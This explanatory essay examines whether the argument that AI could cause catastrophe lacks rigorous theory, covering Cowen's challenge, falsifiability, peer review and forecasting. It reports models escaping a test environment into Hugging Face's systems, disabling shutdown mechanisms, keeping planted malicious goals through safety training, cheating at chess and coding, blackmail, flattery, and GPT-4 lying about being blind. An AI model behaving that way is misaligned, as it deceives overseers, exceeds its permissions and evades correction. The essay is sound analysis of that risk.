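# The criticism that AI safety lacks rigorous theory, and the formal work that could answer it

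## The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, as a chain of steps

Some researchers and company heads in artificial intelligence (AI) think that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures, including the chief executives of leading AI companies, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control over AI as one of several categories of risk. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also cautions that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Other people reject the argument as unscientific. The economist Tyler Cowen, for one, wants to see a model of it.

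The argument is easier to judge in pieces, because someone can accept one of its claims and reject the next. The claims concern technology, training, what agents do and how people respond.

### The basic vocabulary

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring something about. A self-driving car is an agent because it plans a route to an address and finds another route when a road closes. Calling the car an agent doesn't imply that it has wishes. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that describing the car as having a goal is useful because it helps people predict what the car will do.

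*Reward* is the score a system receives for what it has just done. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. The owner never writes down a rule for sitting, and never finds out directly whether the dog has learned to obey or to get biscuits.

A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences by giving each outcome a number. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might give 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to staying dry with an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, and carrying it is worth 8. An *expected-utility maximiser* always takes the option with the highest average, so it carries the umbrella. If the chance of rain were 10%, leaving the umbrella at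 home would be worth 9 on average, so it would do that instead. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, points out that humans do not obviously choose this way, and it is unclear whether very advanced AI would.

Reward and utility are easy to confuse. Reward is what the trainer gives the agent, while a utility function describes what the agent ends up preferring. Much of the argument depends on the possibility that the agent ends up preferring something other than what the trainer rewarded.

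*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An estate agent who urges a client to take the first offer, because the agent prefers a quick commission to a slightly larger one, is *misaligned* with the client. Misalignment can be very mild. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned on the usual definitions but not dangerous. The catastrophe argument needs an agent that would give its own aims more weight than the harm of pushing humanity aside.

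### The links

In plain words, the chain to catastrophe runs like this:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work of AI research, so research speeds up and yields very capable agents.
2. Developers train these agents on imperfect measures of what they want.
3. Training gives some of the agents aims that nobody intended.
4. Agents with such aims seek power, because power helps with almost any aim.
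5. People fail to stop them.
6. The result is permanent: extinction, or a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

Other versions divide the argument into different steps, but their content is much the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, for example, has six premises and assigns a probability to each.

AI companies already use AI in their own research, and they have strong commercial reasons to build agents that can work alone on long projects. This may or may not lead to a runaway acceleration, but the argument may depend on that less than people assume. Early versions of the argument relied on a sudden jump in ability, but Burden notes that several later writers have described in detail how gradual progress could also lead to a catastrophe. Disproving the sudden jump would show that people have more time, which is important, but it would not refute the later steps.

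The claim about imperfect measures has the best evidence. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head, so it saw none, and stopped watering. 80,000 Hours reports a case from 2026 in which OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally. The models broke out of their confined environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had asked them to escape. The harm was small, but unlike the toy tomato-watering agent, these were capable general-purpose systems.

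Unintended aims can arise even when the measure is a good one. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a game, but it also learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, because training had rewarded both habits together. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such cases scale up, because they mostly involve very simple systems, and a language model trained on most of what people have written is unlikely to mistake keys for the point of the game. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

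That reply seems only partly convincing. The conversation tested only what a model says about a bad plan, and the models that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. But Thorstad is right that no known misgeneralised goal comes close to the kind the chain requires.

The next step goes from aims to power. An agent with almost any long-term aim has a use for staying in operation, keeping its aims unchanged and gaining resources, because these help it achieve that aim. This pattern is called *instrumental convergence*. The step is weakest in assuming that an agent will pursue by any means whatever is useful to it. Most people could use more money, but they do not rob banks to get it. A further objection, which Burden reports from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is that designers do not pick designs at random. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows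 leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with them all shut, so a trait shared by most possible designs may be rare in the ones people build.

Observation has not settled the point. In some controlled tests, models have disabled their own shutdown mechanism because shutting down would have stopped them from finishing a task. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted in May 2026 that no major company had reported clear evidence of its systems trying to undermine human control or gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger very seriously, agrees that substantial evidence of this is missing, but says it might not appear at this stage anyway. This is reasonable, but it means that a few years without such evidence would count for little against the argument, and critics can fairly complain about that.

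Even a strong tendency to seek power would do no harm if developers could find it and train it away. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) therefore treats the difficulty of removing it before release as a separate premise. Some evidence supports this premise. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, deliberately gave models simple malicious goals, and the models kept those goals through standard safety training while appearing harmless. AI systems also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The rest of this step concerns companies, which may race one another, use new systems internally before outsiders have examined them, or decide that the risk is worth taking.

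The loss of control could be permanent, because the systems would be far more capable than the people trying to regain it. This could happen without human extinction. In a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, society hands more and more work to systems that pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, and people gradually lose influence without any single moment of defeat. Some philosophers deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe, and no experiment could settle that question.

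Every step on the list has to hold for this route to end in disaster, but there are other routes. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 interviews with safety researchers from 2023 and early 2024. Seven interviewees accepted the takeover story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or the decay of human institutions. Showing that one step in the takeover story fails would not address those concerns.

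### How the argument developed

For its first fifty years, writing about AI risk was speculative, and the writers often said so. Alan Turing admitted in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he defended conjecture as a guide to research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a machine better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that this could lead to human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the visionary fringe. Burden thinks such doubts were fair, because neither a formal framework nor observations supported the claims.

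In the 2000s, the argument began to draw on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its preferences, and Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. By the institute's own account, its original purpose was to *speed up* the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years Yudkowsky had come to see alignment as a problem and the institute changed course. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their utility functions from change "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012) added in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so greater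 intelligence would not by itself bring better aims. Both made their case mainly in prose. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a name it said reflected its "shifting priorities toward more technical research" (MIRI, 2013), and it spent the next five years largely on foundational mathematics. Its leaders later lost confidence that this work would succeed in time, and they now campaign for a halt to AI development.

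Neural networks, which learn from examples, began to work very well around 2012, and researchers could then test trained systems instead of imagining them. The tomato-waterer comes from an early set of these tests, in which leading algorithms of the day did badly. The public case for concern was slower to change. Zershaaneh's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* describes the organisation's 2022 article as "mostly theoretical" and its replacement as drawing on recent experiments. Several researchers in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that one of the field's mistakes was relying too much on theoretical argument. Much of the newer work has come from companies and non-profits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that often publishes quickly on its own forums and on preprint servers, without traditional peer review.

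### Five kinds of work that people call theory

"Theoretical" in that complaint means roughly "argued without data". Critics who say that the catastrophe argument lacks a theory usually mean the word in a different sense, and at least five kinds of work could be called a theory.

One is the *theorem*, a statement that follows from stated assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom "primarily philosophical" and set out to supply the mathematics. They divided a model universe into regions and gave an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each region's final state. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, but can collect resources there that at least replace what it uses to collect them, and can spend them in regions it does value. Collecting those resources then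 never lowers its total utility and may raise it. For agents of this kind, indifference alone would therefore not keep people safe. The proof does not establish whether any trained system is such an agent, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their conclusion holds only insofar as such simple models apply to reality.

A *mechanistic model* describes the parts of a process and how they affect one another. Epidemiologists use one to derive a curve of infections from how often people meet and how easily the disease passes between them. An equivalent for AI would derive a system's tendencies from how each round of reward changes the odds of each behaviour. Researchers could then predict what would happen under a training scheme nobody has tried. Those predictions could be badly wrong if the model left out an important part, and only comparison with real trained systems would reveal the error.

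An *economic model* describes how people and firms respond to costs and incentives. Two companies might both prefer six more months of testing, but if each gains by releasing first, neither waits. That is enough to explain how sensible, well-meaning people might release a system they distrust. Economists can use similar tools to estimate how fast research would go if AI did most of the labour. The answer depends on quantities such as how far extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, and a precise-looking estimate can rest on a guess about one of them.

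A *probability estimate* puts a number on someone's degree of belief. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) put it at 0.38%. Such estimates help people decide how much to spend on prevention and notice disagreements that words such as "serious risk" would hide. But they are poor evidence that the danger is real, because they are only what people concluded from whatever evidence they had.

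Last, an *empirical law* is a regularity that researchers fit to measurements. The best-known examples in AI are the scaling laws for language models. As developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power together, the model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the increase. For example, with an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase cuts the error by about a fifth, since 10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79. Some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, so it is reasonable to extend them a little further. But they describe only prediction error, which could fall as predicted whether or not the model's aims were harmless.

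Studies often mix these kinds. The "biological anchors" forecast extended trends in the cost of training to estimate when someone could afford to train a model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and it gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055. The cost trends are data, but using the brain as the yardstick is a judgement that affects the forecast date.

The steps also call for different kinds of work. Measured trends and economic models can help predict how fast research will go, and mechanistic models can help explain what training produces. A theorem can show what an agent with given aims would do, but it is little help in predicting whether a company's board would switch the agent off. Only a probability estimate can cover the whole chain, and it relies on somebody's judgement about each step.

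## What critics ask for: a model, a test and peer review

Critics who call the catastrophe argument unscientific may mean that nobody has turned it into a mathematical model, that no observation could count against it, or that outside experts have not reviewed it. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others. For example, doctors can test whether a pill cures headaches without a mathematical model, and journals publish many models that nobody has tested.

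### A model of how the world would end

In May 2023 Tyler Cowen discussed AI with Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk. Excerpts appear in a forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* (2023). Cowen said that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. After about 20 years of serious discussion, he reported, "there isn't a single model done". For COVID and climate change, anyone can look up a model, decide whether they like its assumptions and see how it does against data. His argument runs roughly like this:

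1. People who predict a disaster should offer a model of it, so that others can inspect the assumptions and compare the results with data.
2. Nobody has such a model for AI.
3. So the people who predict an AI disaster have not yet made a scientific case.

Cowen said he would not dismiss any idea, and he invited people worried about AI risk to join the scientific discussion. But according to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks they are too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

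Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as a model. By May 2023, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had published their theorem about resources, Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved theorems about power-seeking, and Joe Carlsmith had put a probability on the whole argument. The biological anchors forecast, Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, and growth models by Robin Hanson and David Roodman dealt with how fast AI might arrive or speed up the economy. If a model of one step is enough, Cowen was wrong. But he had asked for a model of the whole process, tested against data, and nobody had one. Carlsmith's estimate covers the whole process, but it rests on his own judgement of each premise.

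One reader of the forum post built a small simulation to fill the gap, in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. By the reader's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, since the collapse follows from what the reader assumed about deception and oversight. Cowen's response also means that equations alone would not satisfy Cowen. Another reader objected that any model at this stage would only give the appearance of knowledge that nobody has.

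Even an untested model is useful, though, because its author has to write down assumptions that people usually leave out. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do today and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Anyone writing a model would have to take a position on both questions, although the model could not settle either. The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample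 of experts, so the general pattern matters more than the exact proportions.

#### Where a probability could come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of Cowen's complaint. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they find only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is right: pointing to similar past events, deriving the number from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

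Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. No reference class is perfect, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the difference between car accidents and AI catastrophe is a matter of degree. But the difference is very large. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. None of these gives much idea of how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

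A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can estimate how often one should happen. They use observations of thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as size increases, then extend that relationship to larger asteroids. They estimate what size would be catastrophic by using data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much dust an impact would throw up and whether it would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. The uncertainty about AI concerns technical progress and how people govern it, and nobody has comparable laws for those. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts based on comparisons with the brain rest on much weaker assumptions than the asteroid calculation. These forecasts also do not cover loss of control.

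That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. In their written explanations, they mostly speculated about how things might go and did not use quantitative models.

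Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base costly policies on such numbers. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they support policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. But they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would increase it.

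Englander is right about that. The authors are also cautious because they think a government needs to justify taking away people's freedom in a way that reasonable people can accept. People can hold this view of government whatever they think about AI, and it does not make the risk small. The authors' argument is convincing against someone who says "the risk is 10%, so ban it", but much less so against someone who says that the risk is unknown and the stakes are very high.

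Another reader pointed out that even with a good theory, forecasters would still need a baseline for AI risk. A climate scientist can model a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions and measure policies against it. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people want to buy. A probability of catastrophe therefore means little unless the forecaster says how much safety work they assumed.

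### A test that the argument could fail

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He called the people who fear killer AI non-scientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know they were getting close to danger. Andreessen has a financial interest in the answer. TIME noted that his fund had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. He in turn accuses safety researchers of being paid to worry, but neither side's financial interest shows whether his criticism is correct.

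Andreessen's question about testing rests on the argument that a scientific claim has to rule something out, and that the claim about AI catastrophe rules out nothing. This is a much better objection than his other one, that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive. The second objection doesn't work against the argument for AI catastrophe as its defenders make it, because a machine can pursue a goal without being alive, as a self-driving car does when it drives to a destination.

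*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) develops this criticism. It comes from Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, and opens by remarking that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. The paper replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that present training methods would give a superintelligent AI preferences very different from human ones, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

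Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about the systems that exist now. They argue that a theory that only predicts what future superintelligent systems will do is unfalsifiable for practical purposes. They do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some present-day evidence. An online appendix to their book lists six cases, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and made antisemitic remarks. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, so it supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of "alien drives". But their own theory is also hard to falsify. People have done almost every bad thing imaginable, so it is hard to think of any misbehaviour that a theory of human drives would rule out. Catastrophe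 also doesn't require alien aims, since an extremely capable system with an ordinary human appetite for power would be dangerous enough to cause one.

The critics have a stronger case when they complain that good behaviour never seems to count against the alien-drives theory. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a model would misbehave in a certain test 30% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If the model misbehaves, they should raise their 50% to 75%, because 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. If it behaves well, they should lower it to about 44%, because 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45) ≈ 0.44. Whenever bad behaviour in a test would support a theory, good behaviour in that test must count against it, at least a little.

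Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is "not very much evidence", because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. This is consistent with the arithmetic, as long as "not very much" isn't taken to mean "none". Barnett and colleagues point to the millions of people who use AI every day without catching it in a murderous plot. Small pieces of evidence can add up only if they are reasonably independent, and a million friendly conversations with one model are close to the same test repeated.

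#### What each link predicts now

The full chain of reasoning leads to one dramatic prediction, which nobody wants to test by waiting to see whether it comes true. But most steps in the chain lead to smaller predictions that people can check much sooner.

| Link | What people can check now | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | How long a task AI can finish, and how much time it saves researchers | Years with little progress on either |
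| Developers train on imperfect measures | How often models earn a high score by cheating | Cheating that disappears as models become more capable |
| Training produces unintended aims | Whether habits from training carry over to unfamiliar situations | Training that reliably produces the intended aim, even there |
| Such agents seek power | Whether agents take extra resources or resist shutdown when that helps with a task | Capable agents that pass up these chances when they have no sign that anyone is watching |
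| People fail to stop them | Whether auditors can find faults that other researchers planted | Auditors who find nearly all of them |
| The result is permanent | Very little | Recovery from a serious loss of control |

Progress on the first link can already be measured. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cited an estimate that the length of task AI could complete by itself was doubling every seven months. That growth has since become faster. If it had stopped, people would have had good reason to worry less.

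The fourth and fifth links are harder to test, because a misaligned system that was clever enough would behave well until it could win. But a system can only follow such a plan if it can tell a test from real use and work out what will happen if it misbehaves. Researchers can measure both abilities. Good behaviour is straightforward evidence when a system lacks them, but weaker evidence when it has them. So the claim is falsifiable in principle, but it becomes harder to test as systems improve. This is a reason to run the tests early rather than wait for clearer evidence.

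Barnett and colleagues make their own testable prediction, that a long period will separate weak AI systems from systems that could kill everyone. They compare AI systems in that period to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. The systems' faults would appear while people could still correct them, just as OpenAI found and fixed problems between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think that engineers will have only one try, because methods that worked on weak systems will have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone.

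The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is consistent with both sides' views. The models cheated on a test, as the second link predicts, but developers found out before the models did much harm. The two sides would disagree about what comes next. It would count against Barnett and colleagues if each new generation of models got around the last set of fixes in ways that were harder to detect. A decline in serious incidents as systems become more capable would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares.

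#### Nuclear war as a comparison

Nuclear war is a problem for the view that people should take a risk seriously only if it has a tested model. No two nuclear-armed states have fought each other with nuclear weapons, so there are no cases from which to estimate how such a war would begin. It might start with a false alarm, a miscalculation in a crisis or a deliberate attack, and nobody has a tested model of which is likely. Governments have still spent decades on hotlines, treaties and safer command systems, and very few people call this work unscientific. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because scientists can model them.

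A critic can fairly reply that the two cases are different. The United States used nuclear weapons on two cities in 1945, and governments have since tested them many times, so nobody doubts that they work. Governments also say publicly that they might use them. Historians know a lot about how ordinary wars begin, and about crises such as the 1962 Cuban crisis, when nuclear war seemed close, but they lack a model of the final decision. With AI, people have observed some parts of the scenario, but not a system that tries to gain lasting power over people for aims it acquired in training.

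The comparison with nuclear war therefore shows that critics can't reasonably demand a tested model of the whole chain of events, but they can still ask for evidence about its parts. People believe in the danger of nuclear war largely because they have observed so many of the parts.

### Review by outside experts

Cowen repeated his criticism in Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025), a podcast episode he recorded that November and December. This time he focused on peer review rather than models. In peer review, independent experts examine a paper before publication. He argued that it has worked for every other science, that people who worry about AI have refused for many years to go through it, and that the burden of proof is therefore on them. He said he had offered to referee papers for free and had told philanthropists that the project would be cheap to support, but was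 still waiting for a call.

Cowen's best example is climate change. Over the years, he said, reviewers found that many different kinds of evidence supported the case for warming, while the claim that its costs are going up turned out to be much weaker. This is a good argument for peer review, but it also weakens his 2023 demand. Climate science earned its standing through separate literatures on separate links in the causal chain, some stronger than others, rather than through a single model that ran from carbon dioxide to the end of civilisation. Cowen could reasonably ask AI safety researchers for the same kind of work.

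He suspects that some leading figures avoid referees because they are less sure of their arguments than they seem. The researchers themselves usually say that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. A paper about a model's behaviour may appear after the developer has replaced the model. The reviews may not be very good, either. Reviewing is hard, unpaid work. So many overworked academics have handed it to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers now post their papers on preprint servers, and their colleagues have often read them before the conference.

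Safety researchers also publish on forums where anyone can read the criticism. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, a 2023 post by the AI professor David Krueger, had moved from neuroscience to publishing on forums and thought it far better than publishing in journals. The commenter wrote that experts discuss posts in public and much faster than journal articles, which they discuss in private.

Krueger disagrees. In *Publish or perish* he recalls conversations with safety researchers outside universities. They first told him they did not need to publish because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he mentioned people they did not know who might have useful expertise, they said they did not know how to write machine-learning papers. When he suggested that they learn or hire someone, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger concluded that funders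 should require work that outsiders can read and use. He added, in what he called a cynical view, that staying unpublished protects researchers from more skilled competitors who might show that their work is wrong.

Several commenters thought this unfair. One noted that anyone can read a forum post, so posting there is an odd way to keep competitors out. Another guessed that for some projects, getting results into a conference would at least halve the amount of research done. The best reply was that researchers deciding whether to publish usually weigh the wrong things. They do all the work of writing the paper, while most of the benefit goes to people they have never met. Even if every researcher judges their own effort correctly, the field as a whole will publish too little.

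Speed is a good reason to post a result before peer review, but not to skip review altogether. This is especially true for the central arguments of AI safety, which have changed much less in 20 years than the models have.

#### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe in detail what can go wrong without enough outside scrutiny. They examine research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues aims that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

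Researchers who taught chimpanzees to sign wrote down impressive moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. For example, a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had also hoped chimpanzees could learn language, then recorded all of his chimp Nim's exchanges with trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

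Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in the research on scheming. They first criticize its use of anecdotes. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. Fewer people mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

They also find that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one experiment, researchers reported that AI models often cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 clearly did, trying to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games. The researchers also counted some unexpected moves as cheating, but these may just have been bad moves.

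Summerfield and colleagues' most important criticism concerns the theory behind these studies. Researchers often tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then give it a conflicting instruction, such as to shut down. If the model sometimes keeps going, they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. The model might waver in the same way, and nobody would be afraid. Without a theory that distinguishes scheming from confusion about instructions, the shutdown result may seem frightening only because of the story the researchers built around it.

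They object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" for the same reason. A chatbot can play many characters, and an actor who plays a gangster is not usually violent offstage.

As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review by July 2025. They want better research because they take the danger seriously, and they do not think scheming is unlikely in future systems.

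These criticisms are strong against claims about how often models scheme, but weaker against claims that a model can do something dangerous at all. A single serious failure can justify action without a control group, as when engineers ground a fleet after a wing falls off one aeroplane. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) similarly argues that if a system passes 99.9% of its safety tests, the failures in the other 0.1% are the most informative part. The comparison with actors also has limits, because the models that broke into Hugging Face carried out a real break-in and were not playing a part in a story about rogue AI.

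Navaie also tried to measure how well alignment researchers check one another's work. In a pilot sample of ten papers, nine substantively discussed their own limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. But a paper that announces a new result can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone and did not report the same figure for ordinary machine-learning papers, so it is unclear whether alignment research is unusual.

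Money and friendship also create a risk of bias. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, its own main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. People who share funders, offices and houses may stop noticing what they all assume. Some of the pressure is towards optimism rather than alarm. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Outside review would help correct both kinds of bias.

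#### What has passed review

Cowen's statement that the worriers refuse peer review was too sweeping even when he first issued his challenge. Bostrom's paper on intelligence and final goals appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. The leading computer science conferences also review papers, and they matter at least as much as journals in that field. NeurIPS accepted a paper with Turner's theorems in 2021, and ICML accepted the study of the agent that collected too many keys in 2022.

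More work has appeared since. In 2024 *American Economic Review: Insights* published a model by the economist Charles Jones of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. It is the kind of model economists ask for, but it takes the chance of extinction as an input, so it cannot help show whether that chance is high. In 2026 *Nature* published experiments in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. These results bear directly on the third link, unintended aims.

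Journals and conferences have therefore covered several links in the argument, mostly those about training and about what agents with given aims would do. They still seem not to have published the full argument with numbers tested against data. Compared with research on climate change, AI safety has only the beginnings of several literatures, and referees have had little chance so far to identify the weak ones.

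### Market prices and superforecasters

Cowen gave two further reasons for doubt in 2025: market prices do not reflect what the worriers claim, and most superforecasters do not agree with them. If markets and forecasts were reliable here, they would be useful substitutes for referees, because traders and forecasters lose something when they are wrong.

He did not say which prices he meant, but long-term interest rates are a natural candidate. Someone who expects to die soon has less reason to save. If people think everyone has a chance *h* of dying each year, money next year is worth only 1 − *h* times as much to them as it otherwise would be, and lenders will want roughly *h* in extra interest. If investors believed in a 50% chance of extinction within 20 years, *h* would be about 3.4% a year (since 0.966^20 ≈ 0.5), and a rise of 3.4 percentage points in interest rates would be hard to miss.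 If no such rise has occurred, most investors probably do not expect a disaster that likely and that soon.

But the test can't detect smaller risks. A 3% chance of extinction over 75 years, about what the typical AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament, comes to roughly 0.04% a year. Interest rates routinely move by more than that for unrelated reasons, yet many people would consider a 3% chance of human extinction an emergency. Prices also only show what investors believe. If investors have not thought much about the question, prices add little to the experts' estimates.

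The appeal to superforecasters conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They trust neither the superforecasters' forecasts nor the AI experts', because a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to such a different event. If people must use someone's forecast, they think the superforecasters' is preferable to the AI experts'.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it. The second does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case the second reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and on those questions the second forecaster's score is only slightly worse. They calculate that, with a common logarithmic scoring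 rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 100,000. If all of those questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Nobody has a record like that on anything resembling AI catastrophe, but a tournament on rare events could show which forecasters habitually overstate small risks. It could not show whether their skill would carry over to forecasting human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection on that point applies to Cowen's superforecasters as much as to the worried experts.

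## The reply that the outline of the danger is already clear

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think people can see the danger without the mathematical model that Cowen asked for, and they do not offer one in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. They reply that people can often know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. They call such predictions "easy calls" and use "hard calls" for predictions that depend on details nobody can work out. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, considers this one of the book's best passages and quotes its examples. A lottery player will almost certainly lose, although nobody knows which numbers the player will choose or which will come up. An ice cube that falls into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

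Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive and how it would attack, but easy to predict that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, everyone will die. Their book tells a long story about an AI called Sable taking over the world, though the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that they offer it only as an example.

### Why nobody can list the moves

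Yudkowsky has long made this argument with chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell the two players' levels apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them. But his belief that Kasparov is stronger still lets him predict who will win.

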